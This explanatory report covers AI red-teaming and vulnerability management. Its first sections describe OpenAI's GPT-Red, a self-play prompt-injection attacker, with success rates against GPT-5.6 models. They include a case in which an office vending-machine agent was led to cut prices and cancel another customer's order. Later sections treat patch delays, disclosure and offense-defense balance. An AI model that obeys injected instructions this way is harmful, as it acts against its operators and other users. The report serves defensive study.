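OpenAI used a smaller model in a controlled experiment to test whether training the attacker helps. It trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could practice on the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. This experiment is better evidence for self-play than any of the GPT-5.6 results, because a finished commercial model differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

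Self-play with a single defender often failed because the attacker settled on one narrow style of attack. Its reward depends only on success, so once a style works against the only defender, the attacker gains nothing by trying others. The defender then trains on little else and overfits to that style, much as it would with a fixed collection of attacks.

When the attacker faces several defenders with different strengths, one style of attack no longer works every time. The attacker does better if it first probes the defender for weaknesses, then designs an attack to fit. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on them, which suggests that the attacker had tailored each attack to its target.

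This is only moderate evidence that using several defenders restored variety. The failures with a single defender come from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI doesn't compare measured variety between the two set-ups. An attack can also fail on another model because of a small difference in wording, even if its basic style is the same.

For the full training run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used a range of its past models as defenders, up to and including GPT-5.5. It then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*.

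Self-play accounts for only part of that gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without seeing the target, and did much better when it could practice on the target first.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

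### What GPT-5.6 resisted

GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in this self-play. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then had it generate a large set of attacks for GPT-5.6's own training. *GPT-Red* reports these main tests of the result for indirect prompt injection, where the attack is in material the agent reads:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out GPT-Red attacks, datasets and domains | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test set | Attacks by anyone except GPT-Red |
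| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | Attackers trained against GPT-5.6, and safeguards outside the model |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Resisted all of them, after a person corrected one grading error | Attacks adapted to GPT-5.6 |

To create the held-out attacks, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded against a defender. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is a harder test than a random split, because the model has to resist stronger attacks than it saw in training. But the same attacker produced both halves, so they may have a lot in common. The ranking also makes the result look slightly better than it should. Some attacks probably reached the top half by chance or because they suited that one defender, and those would succeed less often against any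 other model, even one with no extra training.

OpenAI also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, along with everything involving coding agents. Resistance to attacks on this held-out data is better evidence that the training transfers to new kinds of work, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker.

The attack success rate of under 4% in the repeated competition exercise is per attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rate for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as 3.77%. If each attempt independently had that chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The real chance could be much lower if most of the successes came from a few weak scenarios.

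GPT-5.6 also had an advantage in this exercise because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks during the exercise, but it couldn't learn the new model's weaknesses over a whole training run.

An outside group has since used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model (*Climbing the Hill*, 2026). The attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts and in 45.0% of cases within ten attempts. GPT-Red had succeeded in 3.32% of its attempts against the same model. The two tests used different scenarios, so the attackers' training may explain only part of the difference.

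OpenAI ran the exercise without the filters and monitors that surround the model in its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often in the same scenarios. But real attackers can use kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, and tests built on GPT-Red can't measure how often those would work.

The results for direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, are stronger. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on Sol. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks in one especially effective class that GPT-Red had found, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

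Resistance to jailbreaks did not show the same improvement. In tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI found Sol about as resistant as GPT-5.5, though it considers those results preliminary. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks, so the training seems to have helped mainly against the types of attack GPT-Red trained on most.

GPT-Red's overall contribution is hard to measure. OpenAI used attacks from its earlier versions to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 therefore leaves out the benefit GPT-5.5 already had, while comparing it with GPT-5.1 includes the effects of every other change OpenAI made in between. OpenAI reports that the training left the model's ordinary abilities intact, so GPT-5.6 didn't become safer simply by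 doing less.

### Tests by outsiders

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it tested the GPT-5.6 models on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks that people found in 28 new scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they tended to work on many models. This table compares Anthropic's results with those from OpenAI's own test, as TechRepublic reports them.

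| Model | GPT-Red's attacks, success per attempt | Gray Swan's human attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Luna, the smallest model, did slightly better than the other two in OpenAI's test but was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol to human attacks. The differences in OpenAI's test are small enough that they could be noise, but even then the test failed to detect a large difference in how well the models resist human attacks.

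Sol had also barely improved on GPT-5.5, which human attacks broke 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. But in OpenAI's exercise, each new model was clearly harder for GPT-Red to break than the last. Most of the latest gain against GPT-Red apparently didn't carry over to newer attacks written by people.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and its own Opus 5 did best, at 2.0%. But it tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference would, if anything, favor the rivals. OpenAI later published a similar figure for Sol, 27.0%, on a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks. Commenting on Anthropic's results, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking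 specific cases.

A developer's choice of test cases therefore matters a great deal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares ordinary injections, which have a fixed goal, with "near-target" ones, whose goal is close to what the user asked for. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo for one attempt and for three.

| Attack's goal | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.8% / 2.3% | 0.7% / 1.5% |
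| Near-target, wrong result | 13.7% / 32.4% | 3.4% / 7.5% |
| Near-target, harmful result | 2.1% / 5.7% | 1.4% / 2.8% |

The two models look almost the same on fixed goals, but Sol was about four times as likely to end up with a wrong result. OpenAI's example goals for GPT-Red are plainly harmful, such as stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. An attacker trained on goals like these may not teach a model to notice when someone has quietly steered it to the wrong answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because all seven models in the study had more trouble with wrong results than with fixed goals.

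### GPT-6 Astra and other laboratories

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. On Gray Swan's larger set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The improvement on this test, which OpenAI didn't write, is much larger than the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol but smaller than the improvement against GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate fell about 18-fold, while the success rate per attempt on Gray Swan's test would have fallen only about 3.5-fold if the 15 attempts were independent. Astra is also a more capable model, and OpenAI used other new training techniques and tested a version with safeguards, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from training against the automated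 attacker.

OpenAI has also changed how it tests for jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests now come from an attacker that wasn't used to generate training data, and the attackers in its multi-turn tests are quite different from those used in training. Astra did well on both. OpenAI still chose the attackers, but these tests come closer to trying a new attack family than the GPT-5.6 exercise did.

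Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. In coding tasks, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, compared with 7.03% against the previous model, Opus 4.8. Shade had 200 tries at each scenario, so even the lower rate was enough to break 13 of 40 at least once. Like OpenAI, Anthropic updated the defender last, testing Opus 5 against an attacker that had trained on earlier models.

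Anthropic also measured how much safeguards outside the model add. Professional attackers' injections succeeded in 11 of 129 browser scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra protection. None succeeded after Anthropic added two safeguards, one that checks incoming text for injections and one that blocks dangerous actions. A true failure rate of about 2% could still produce zero failures in 129 scenarios. But the result suggests that a model's own resistance, which is all that the GPT-Red tests measure, may matter less than the system around it.

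Academic groups have tried simpler versions of the same idea. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which an attacker first learns to break a fixed model, and a defender then trains on its attacks. This is close to how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 itself. It is easier to run than full self-play because only one model changes at a time, but the attacker can't respond to what the defender learns.

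### A cycle that improves itself

OpenAI hopes that GPT-Red has started a "flywheel" for safety. A stronger attacker would help train more robust models, and those models, being harder to break, would help train a stronger attacker. Part of this has already happened in OpenAI's experiments, where later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, old or new. The attacker therefore didn't seem to lose earlier skills as it gained new ones.

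The cycle could slow down as the defenders improve, because an attacker learns mainly from its successes. Astra now resists 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, so an attacker would earn a reward about once in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI could design harder scenarios or reward partial progress, but people would then have to supply some of the new difficulty. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

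The method also takes a lot of computation. GPT-Red used about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so most universities and small companies couldn't reproduce the project. OpenAI can spread that computation over several models, since one attacker can help train all of them. But GPT-5.6's results on jailbreaks suggest that each new kind of attack needs its own training.

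A more serious problem is that OpenAI builds the attacker, GPT-Red, and uses it both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. If GPT-Red never tries some kind of attack, GPT-5.6 doesn't learn to resist it, and the score stays high because the test doesn't include it either. Sol, Terra and Luna rank in the reverse order on Gray Swan's test, as one might expect from such a blind spot. Outside tests are the obvious remedy, but they need to be updated regularly, since Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed security benchmarks soon go out of date.

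GPT-Red is itself dangerous because OpenAI trained it to break other systems. OpenAI uses it only internally and keeps it separate from the models it sells, so that customers can't use its ability to attack systems. The remaining risk is theft. OpenAI has introduced encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's internal checkpoints (saved copies of the model), but these protections may not cover GPT-Red because it is based on GPT-5.5.

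A stolen copy of GPT-Red would be least useful against the models that had trained on its attacks. The main victims would probably be people using older models or other companies' agents. When OpenAI replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks on earlier GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often.

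## Fixing flaws, disclosing them and restricting access to models

Finding a flaw protects the machines at risk only once they are running a fix. The *repair delay* is the time between a defender finding the flaw and the fix running on those machines. AI has shortened some parts of this delay much more than others.

### From report to installed fix

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, document their repairs unusually well. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how he and six other experienced maintainers handle a security report. They usually reply within an hour, then take from hours to several days to work out whether the claim is true. Most reports turn out not to describe a security problem. For the few that do, the team and the reporter agree on a severity and draft a fix.

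Most fixes can wait for the next regular release, but in October 2026 curl brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix one serious flaw. Stenberg (2026) announced a week beforehand, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, that the release would fix this flaw and 21 lesser ones. He gave no details that attackers could use to exploit the serious flaw before the release. Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw in curl that spring, so curl had more flaws left to find than that result suggested.

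| Step | Where AI helps | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Supplies an input that triggers the flaw | Deciding whether an attacker could really use it |
| Ranking | Suggests a severity | Correcting ratings that are too high |
| Writing a fix | Drafts a patch | Making sure a maintainer understands it |
| Testing | Runs the program's tests | Checking behavior that no test covers |
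| Releasing | Little so far | Choosing a date, warning the people who depend on the program |
| Installing | Finds machines that lack the update | Planned downtime, equipment that nobody can update |

A bug that can be reproduced can still be harmless, for example because no attacker can reach the faulty code. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), each came with a way to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested patch. But of the first 34 that curl made public, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

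Severity ranking has a similar problem. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Claude marks nearly everything as urgent, the maintainers have to redo the ranking themselves.

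AI companies have the least influence over installing patches. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google's security products chief, deSouza (2026), writes that most organizations already couldn't fix all their vulnerabilities. Some still track them in spreadsheets and overlook whole systems. Each machine needs an owner and a time when it can safely be offline. Patching medical devices and industrial controllers often requires the manufacturer's involvement, and if no patch is feasible, the owner has to protect them another way, such as by isolating them from the rest of the network. Even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026).

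Updating at once isn't always safe either. Attackers sometimes plant malicious code in an update to a shared library, and deSouza acknowledges that this conflicts with the advice to install new versions immediately.

### How well AI writes the fixes

The seven teams' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and produced working patches for 43 of those 54, or 68% of all 63. A patch counted as working if it stopped the known triggering inputs and the program could still pass its tests.

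Those checks are good evidence that a patch stops one known attack, but weaker evidence that it fixes the underlying bug. A patch might reject the file that caused a crash while a slightly different file still triggers the same bug. It might also break a feature that has no test. A maintainer who knows the program can often spot both problems, which is one reason people still review patches.

CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, is closer to everyday use. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that it had used CodeMender to contribute 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, or about three a week. Its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. The number of rejected drafts isn't public, so the success rate is unknown. CodeMender can also rewrite working code so that a whole kind of flaw can't occur, which may be more valuable than fixing flaws one at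 a time.

Companies have patched their own software much faster than open-source projects have. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since it released Claude Security, a scanning product. It attributes the speed largely to these customers owning the code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination. If that is right, writing the patch was not the main obstacle to fixing open-source flaws. But the figure doesn't show how serious the customers' flaws were or how many of the patches turned out to work.

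Open-source maintainers have had a more mixed experience with AI-written code. In a newsletter of October 24, Stenberg (2026) describes a steep rise in proposed changes to curl made partly with AI, some of which are poor and come with long generated explanations. He suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agent wrote. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time. If contributors can't explain a patch, it saves the maintainer little work, because someone still has to find out what it does.

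### Where Anthropic's findings get stuck

The best public record of the whole process is a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
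| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a published version | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the 5,087 findings reported to them. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step, and no one had reviewed five in six of the possible flaws. But the firms had also confirmed over 4,000 findings that Anthropic had not reported. Some of those are duplicates of known bugs, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Adding reviewers alone would therefore mostly move the backlog from review to reporting.

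Critics have made the record look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the status labels in Anthropic's detailed ledger to count only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. The dashboard's own total is 629, up from the 421 reported in Garrity's September article, so by this measure maintainers had fixed about 208 more. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also points out that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

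At a rate of 208 fixes in about two months, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported findings would take more than three years. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are wrong or describe bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, and many are recent. But Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws over the same two months.

VulnCheck also objects that Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are real while marking over 1,600 as duplicates. The percentage covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and the real ones include bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix. It is therefore a poor guide to how many reports a maintainer will find useful. It also doesn't contradict curl's much worse experience, because curl had asked for a scan and received the raw results.

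VulnCheck interprets the duplicates as flaws that other people found first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, which may be worse for maintainers. By early October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them in bulk, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A month later the dashboard showed only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn reports. Volunteers apparently received well over a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic was already reporting to them.

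Checking findings more carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small AI search for flaws, cross-checks each finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can follow. It says that projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. That figure is self-reported and covers only 15 projects, but 120 well-supported reports may lead to more repairs per hour of a volunteer's time than thousands of unchecked ones.

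### Maintainers and bug bounties

In 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. At one point in October 2026 it received about ten a day, roughly 20 times as many. Reports and inquiries to OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that the private security list for the Linux kernel had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs.

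The problem has also changed. In 2025, maintainers mostly complained about "slop", confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates the change to spring 2026, when many more of the reports became relevant. Handling a correct report takes maintainers days of work, much longer than rejecting a nonsensical one.

Several *bug bounties*, programs that pay people who report flaws, have stopped:

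- curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of low-quality AI reports.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool for open-source software, stopped accepting reports on March 27.
- Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, then paused its own program, because its rewards came from that pool, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.
- Google paused its open-source program in the autumn because of a flood of AI submissions, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

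The Internet Bug Bounty set aside 80% of its rewards for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. That split made sense when finding flaws was the harder task. HackerOne, which runs the program, has paused it, citing the changing balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them.

Ending the payments doesn't seem to have solved the problem. curl's heaviest load came nine months after it stopped paying bounties, though the load might have been heavier still if it had kept paying them. People who run AI searches also want credit, practice or publicity, and some want the software fixed.

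Companies and governments have begun funding work to fix software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program to receive vulnerability reports and coordinate fixes. Around the same time, industry groups announced at least five projects with similar aims. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that one of them, Lightwell, has $5 billion in backing from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat and had remediated 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October. Lightwell concentrates on the software versions that Red Hat's business customers run, so volunteers may still have to fix everything else.

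### Why telling the supplier first works less well now

Under *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's supplier privately and publishes the details later. Anthropic follows the convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on the supplier to fix the flaw, and the delay after a patch gives users time to install it.

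This arrangement assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. The chance that someone will grows with the delay, much as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If the chance is 2% each month, it is about 6% over a three-month delay. If it is 20% each month, it is about 49% over the same period. The other finder may be a responsible researcher, but the supplier can't count on that.

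Nobody has measured the monthly chance well, but several signs suggest AI has raised it. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found and reported the 45 items in Anthropic's email if curl hadn't asked for the scan. Anthropic's duplicates also show that repeated searches often find the same bug, although those searches all used one company's models and might overlap more than searches by strangers would.

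Forescout, a security company, ran eight models five times each on an old version of OpenNDS, a program that provides Wi-Fi login pages. Three models from different companies found the same serious flaw in four of the 40 runs. That is a low rate, but anyone looking for flaws can run the models again. The flaw had been public since 2023, so the models may have been trained on text about it. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also found a flaw that Forescout's own analysts had missed.

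Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because tools like the one Google found in November can turn the fix into an exploit. The 45-day gap protects users of open-source software less, since the patch itself discloses the flaw. A supplier can shorten the period of danger by releasing the fix and the announcement together, as curl did in October, and by making updates automatic, but neither measure helps the owner of a machine that can't be updated.

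curl has now given up private handling for most flaws. Since October 26 it has asked people to report anything of low or medium severity in public, and keeps only high and critical flaws secret. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, presents this as a survival measure for exhausted maintainers. It lets outsiders help to assess a report and write the fix, and may discourage duplicates, since anyone can look up what others have reported. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity, so the change removes a great deal of private work.

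The drawback is that attackers can read about a minor flaw before a fix exists. This is a reasonable risk if minor flaws really are minor. But deSouza warns that AI agents can chain several of them into a serious attack, which would make severity ratings a less reliable guide to what is safe to publish.

### Giving defenders the model first

If attackers and defenders will eventually have the same tools, defenders gain by having them earlier. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on their code could affect more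 than 100 million people.

Several of the first partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. These are early reports from participants, chosen by the company that sells the model, but outsiders can see the increase in published patches. Responding to the same update, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws Anthropic had counted were patched. Both can be true, because a large company can repair its own product quickly while a volunteer project can't.

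Access has since widened in stages:

| When in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations | Mythos Preview |
| Early June | About 150 more | Mythos Preview, once they met security requirements |
| June | The general public | Claude Fable 5, with security work that could also help attackers blocked |
| August | Business customers of Claude Security | Scan results and suggested patches from Mythos 5, but not the model itself |

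At the start of June, Anthropic wrote that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Fable 5, released later that month, blocks *dual-use* work, which serves both attackers and defenders. This also hinders honest defenders, who often need to build an exploit to find out whether a flaw matters. A separate program lifts some restrictions on other Claude models for security professionals Anthropic has vetted.

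The August arrangement is meant to separate the two uses. Anthropic says the main danger is direct access, because an attacker can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch can't ask for an exploit. A person must also approve each patch. These limits should reduce misuse considerably, but a detailed report of a flaw in shared open-source code is also useful to an attacker, so the protection still depends on knowing who the customers are and what they scan.

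OpenAI has its own programs, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, which Poireault considers part of the same 2026 shift as Glasswing.

The main objection to all of these programs is that everyone outside them has to wait. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, but Glasswing had admitted only about 200 organizations by June. A small hospital or local water company benefits when a partner fixes software it uses, but only after it installs the update. The programs do not help secure software that no partner owns or scans. Published patches may also put outsiders in more danger for a while.

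A general release without safeguards would have given those outsiders the same model, but criminals would have got it on the same day. Small organizations would probably have been worse off, since they have the fewest people to act on what a model finds. Even large organizations with access can't always fix the flaws they find. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had approached the company after using frontier models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix.

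The head start that restricted access gives defenders is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which meant December 2026 at the earliest. By November, about one in eight reported open-source flaws had been fixed, so defenders had used much of their head start to find flaws that were still open.

### Whether to publish attack methods

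Researchers who invent an attack method face a harder choice than those who find a single bug, because the method works on many targets and there may be no single supplier who can fix them all.

Panfilov and colleagues released all the attack algorithms their agents designed, along with the code for testing them. In *Claudini*, they argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes about them. They say publishing the methods helps people build defenses, and withholding them would help only attackers, who would find them anyway. They also see little potential for serious misuse, partly because the methods need white-box access.

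The case for disclosure depends on the claim that attackers would find the methods anyway, which is plausible here. The starting methods were already public, and one of the two best agents ran on a $20 subscription with five data-center GPUs. Secrecy would have delayed a capable attacker only slightly, but it would have left other researchers testing their defenses against weaker attacks. The benefit to defenders is mostly in the future, however, because a developer can train its next model to resist the new attacks but can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

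In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld both their methods and the names of the algorithms in which they had found weaknesses. A flaw in an algorithm's mathematics can't be patched like a programming mistake. Fixing it may require replacing the algorithm in every product that uses it, and the devices at both ends of a connection have to support the replacement. Publishing the method before then would help attackers, while most users could do nothing with it. Replacing an encryption algorithm also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

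Withholding details also has drawbacks. Independent cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and organizations can't tell which of their systems to replace first. The details may not stay secret, either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group with a similar model might do the same and not announce it.

The two cases differ mainly in what defenders and attackers could do with the details. The argument for publishing is strongest when defenders can act on the information at once and attackers would gain little they couldn't soon work out themselves. There is much more reason to wait when the method would give attackers a new ability against systems in use and a fix doesn't exist or will take years to install. Anthropic seems to have applied roughly this test. A few weeks before the December announcement, it published its lattice attack, which requires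 far too much computation for anyone to carry out.

Developers and researchers can also publish what defenders need without publishing the attack itself. When curl announced its serious flaw a week early, users learned when to update but not where the flaw was. The two companies gave no date and had no fix of their own to offer, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. That tells defenders which algorithms to move to and gives attackers only a broad hint about where to look.

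## How automation shifts the balance between attack and defense

Whether to publish an attack method or restrict a model depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker can achieve with a given investment compared with a defender. A new tool can shift this balance even when both sides get it at the same time, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in one useful target, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.

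The balance between attack and defense depends mainly on how hard flaws are to find, who finds them first, how long they take to fix, how many targets there are, and whether the flaws eventually run out. Automation makes searching easier for everyone, so most of the disagreement is about the other four factors.

### More searching helps attackers first, then defenders

The balance between attack and defense can shift even when both sides double their effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why with the example of a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so building the second half is worth much more than building the first.

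Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, and measure each side's effort by the number of flaws it expects to find: A for the attacker and D for the defender. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Until one side has found everything,

expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

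| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender more. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

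The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several assumptions, for example by letting discoveries overlap or get harder over time, and the overall pattern held.

The model also assumes that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. This assumption matters more now, because by November 2026 maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the open-source findings that Anthropic had reported to them. D should therefore count only the flaws that defenders have fixed, rather than all the flaws they have found. By that measure, a lot of open-source software is probably still in the upper half of the table, where more searching helps attackers.

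The balance also depends on how quickly new code adds flaws. If programmers add *r* flaws a year and defenders remove each existing flaw at a rate of *d* a year, the number of flaws settles at about *r*/*d*. If AI let programmers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, the added flaws would cancel out a tenfold improvement in finding and fixing them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automation to favor defenders decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws and find them faster than new ones arrive.

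### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Each flaw is usually harder to find than the last. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure how fast the required computing power grows. By their calculations, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time might take twice as many machines, and the next bug might take twice as many again.

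This happens because many inputs trigger some flaws and almost none trigger others. If a random input has probability *p*ᵢ of triggering flaw *i*, then the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is the sum over all flaws of

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

The fuzzer finds the flaws with a large *p*ᵢ quickly. The remaining flaws have a tiny *p*ᵢ, so it needs many more inputs to find each one.

Finding new bugs takes more and more computing power, which helps a defender who searches first and fixes the bugs found. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five more critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find another five. A defender who doesn't fix the bugs gets no such protection, since an attacker with a similar fuzzer can find the same ones with relatively little computing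 power.

Böhme and Falk tested only fuzzers, but AI agents, unlike fuzzers, don't search at random. A better agent can make a flaw easier to find without more machines, which amounts to raising the flaw's *p*ᵢ. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a team at Arizona State University that found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models. The total rose to about 600 after the team improved its workflow and to about 1,000 after it trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, so the first search had clearly missed many of the kernel's flaws.

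Tony Anscombe, who wrote that article, hopes that AI will eventually work through all old code, after which only better models would find anything new in it, though he admits this may be misplaced optimism. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is finite but far from exhausted, because each better model exposes flaws that the previous one couldn't reach. AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the Arizona results fit it.

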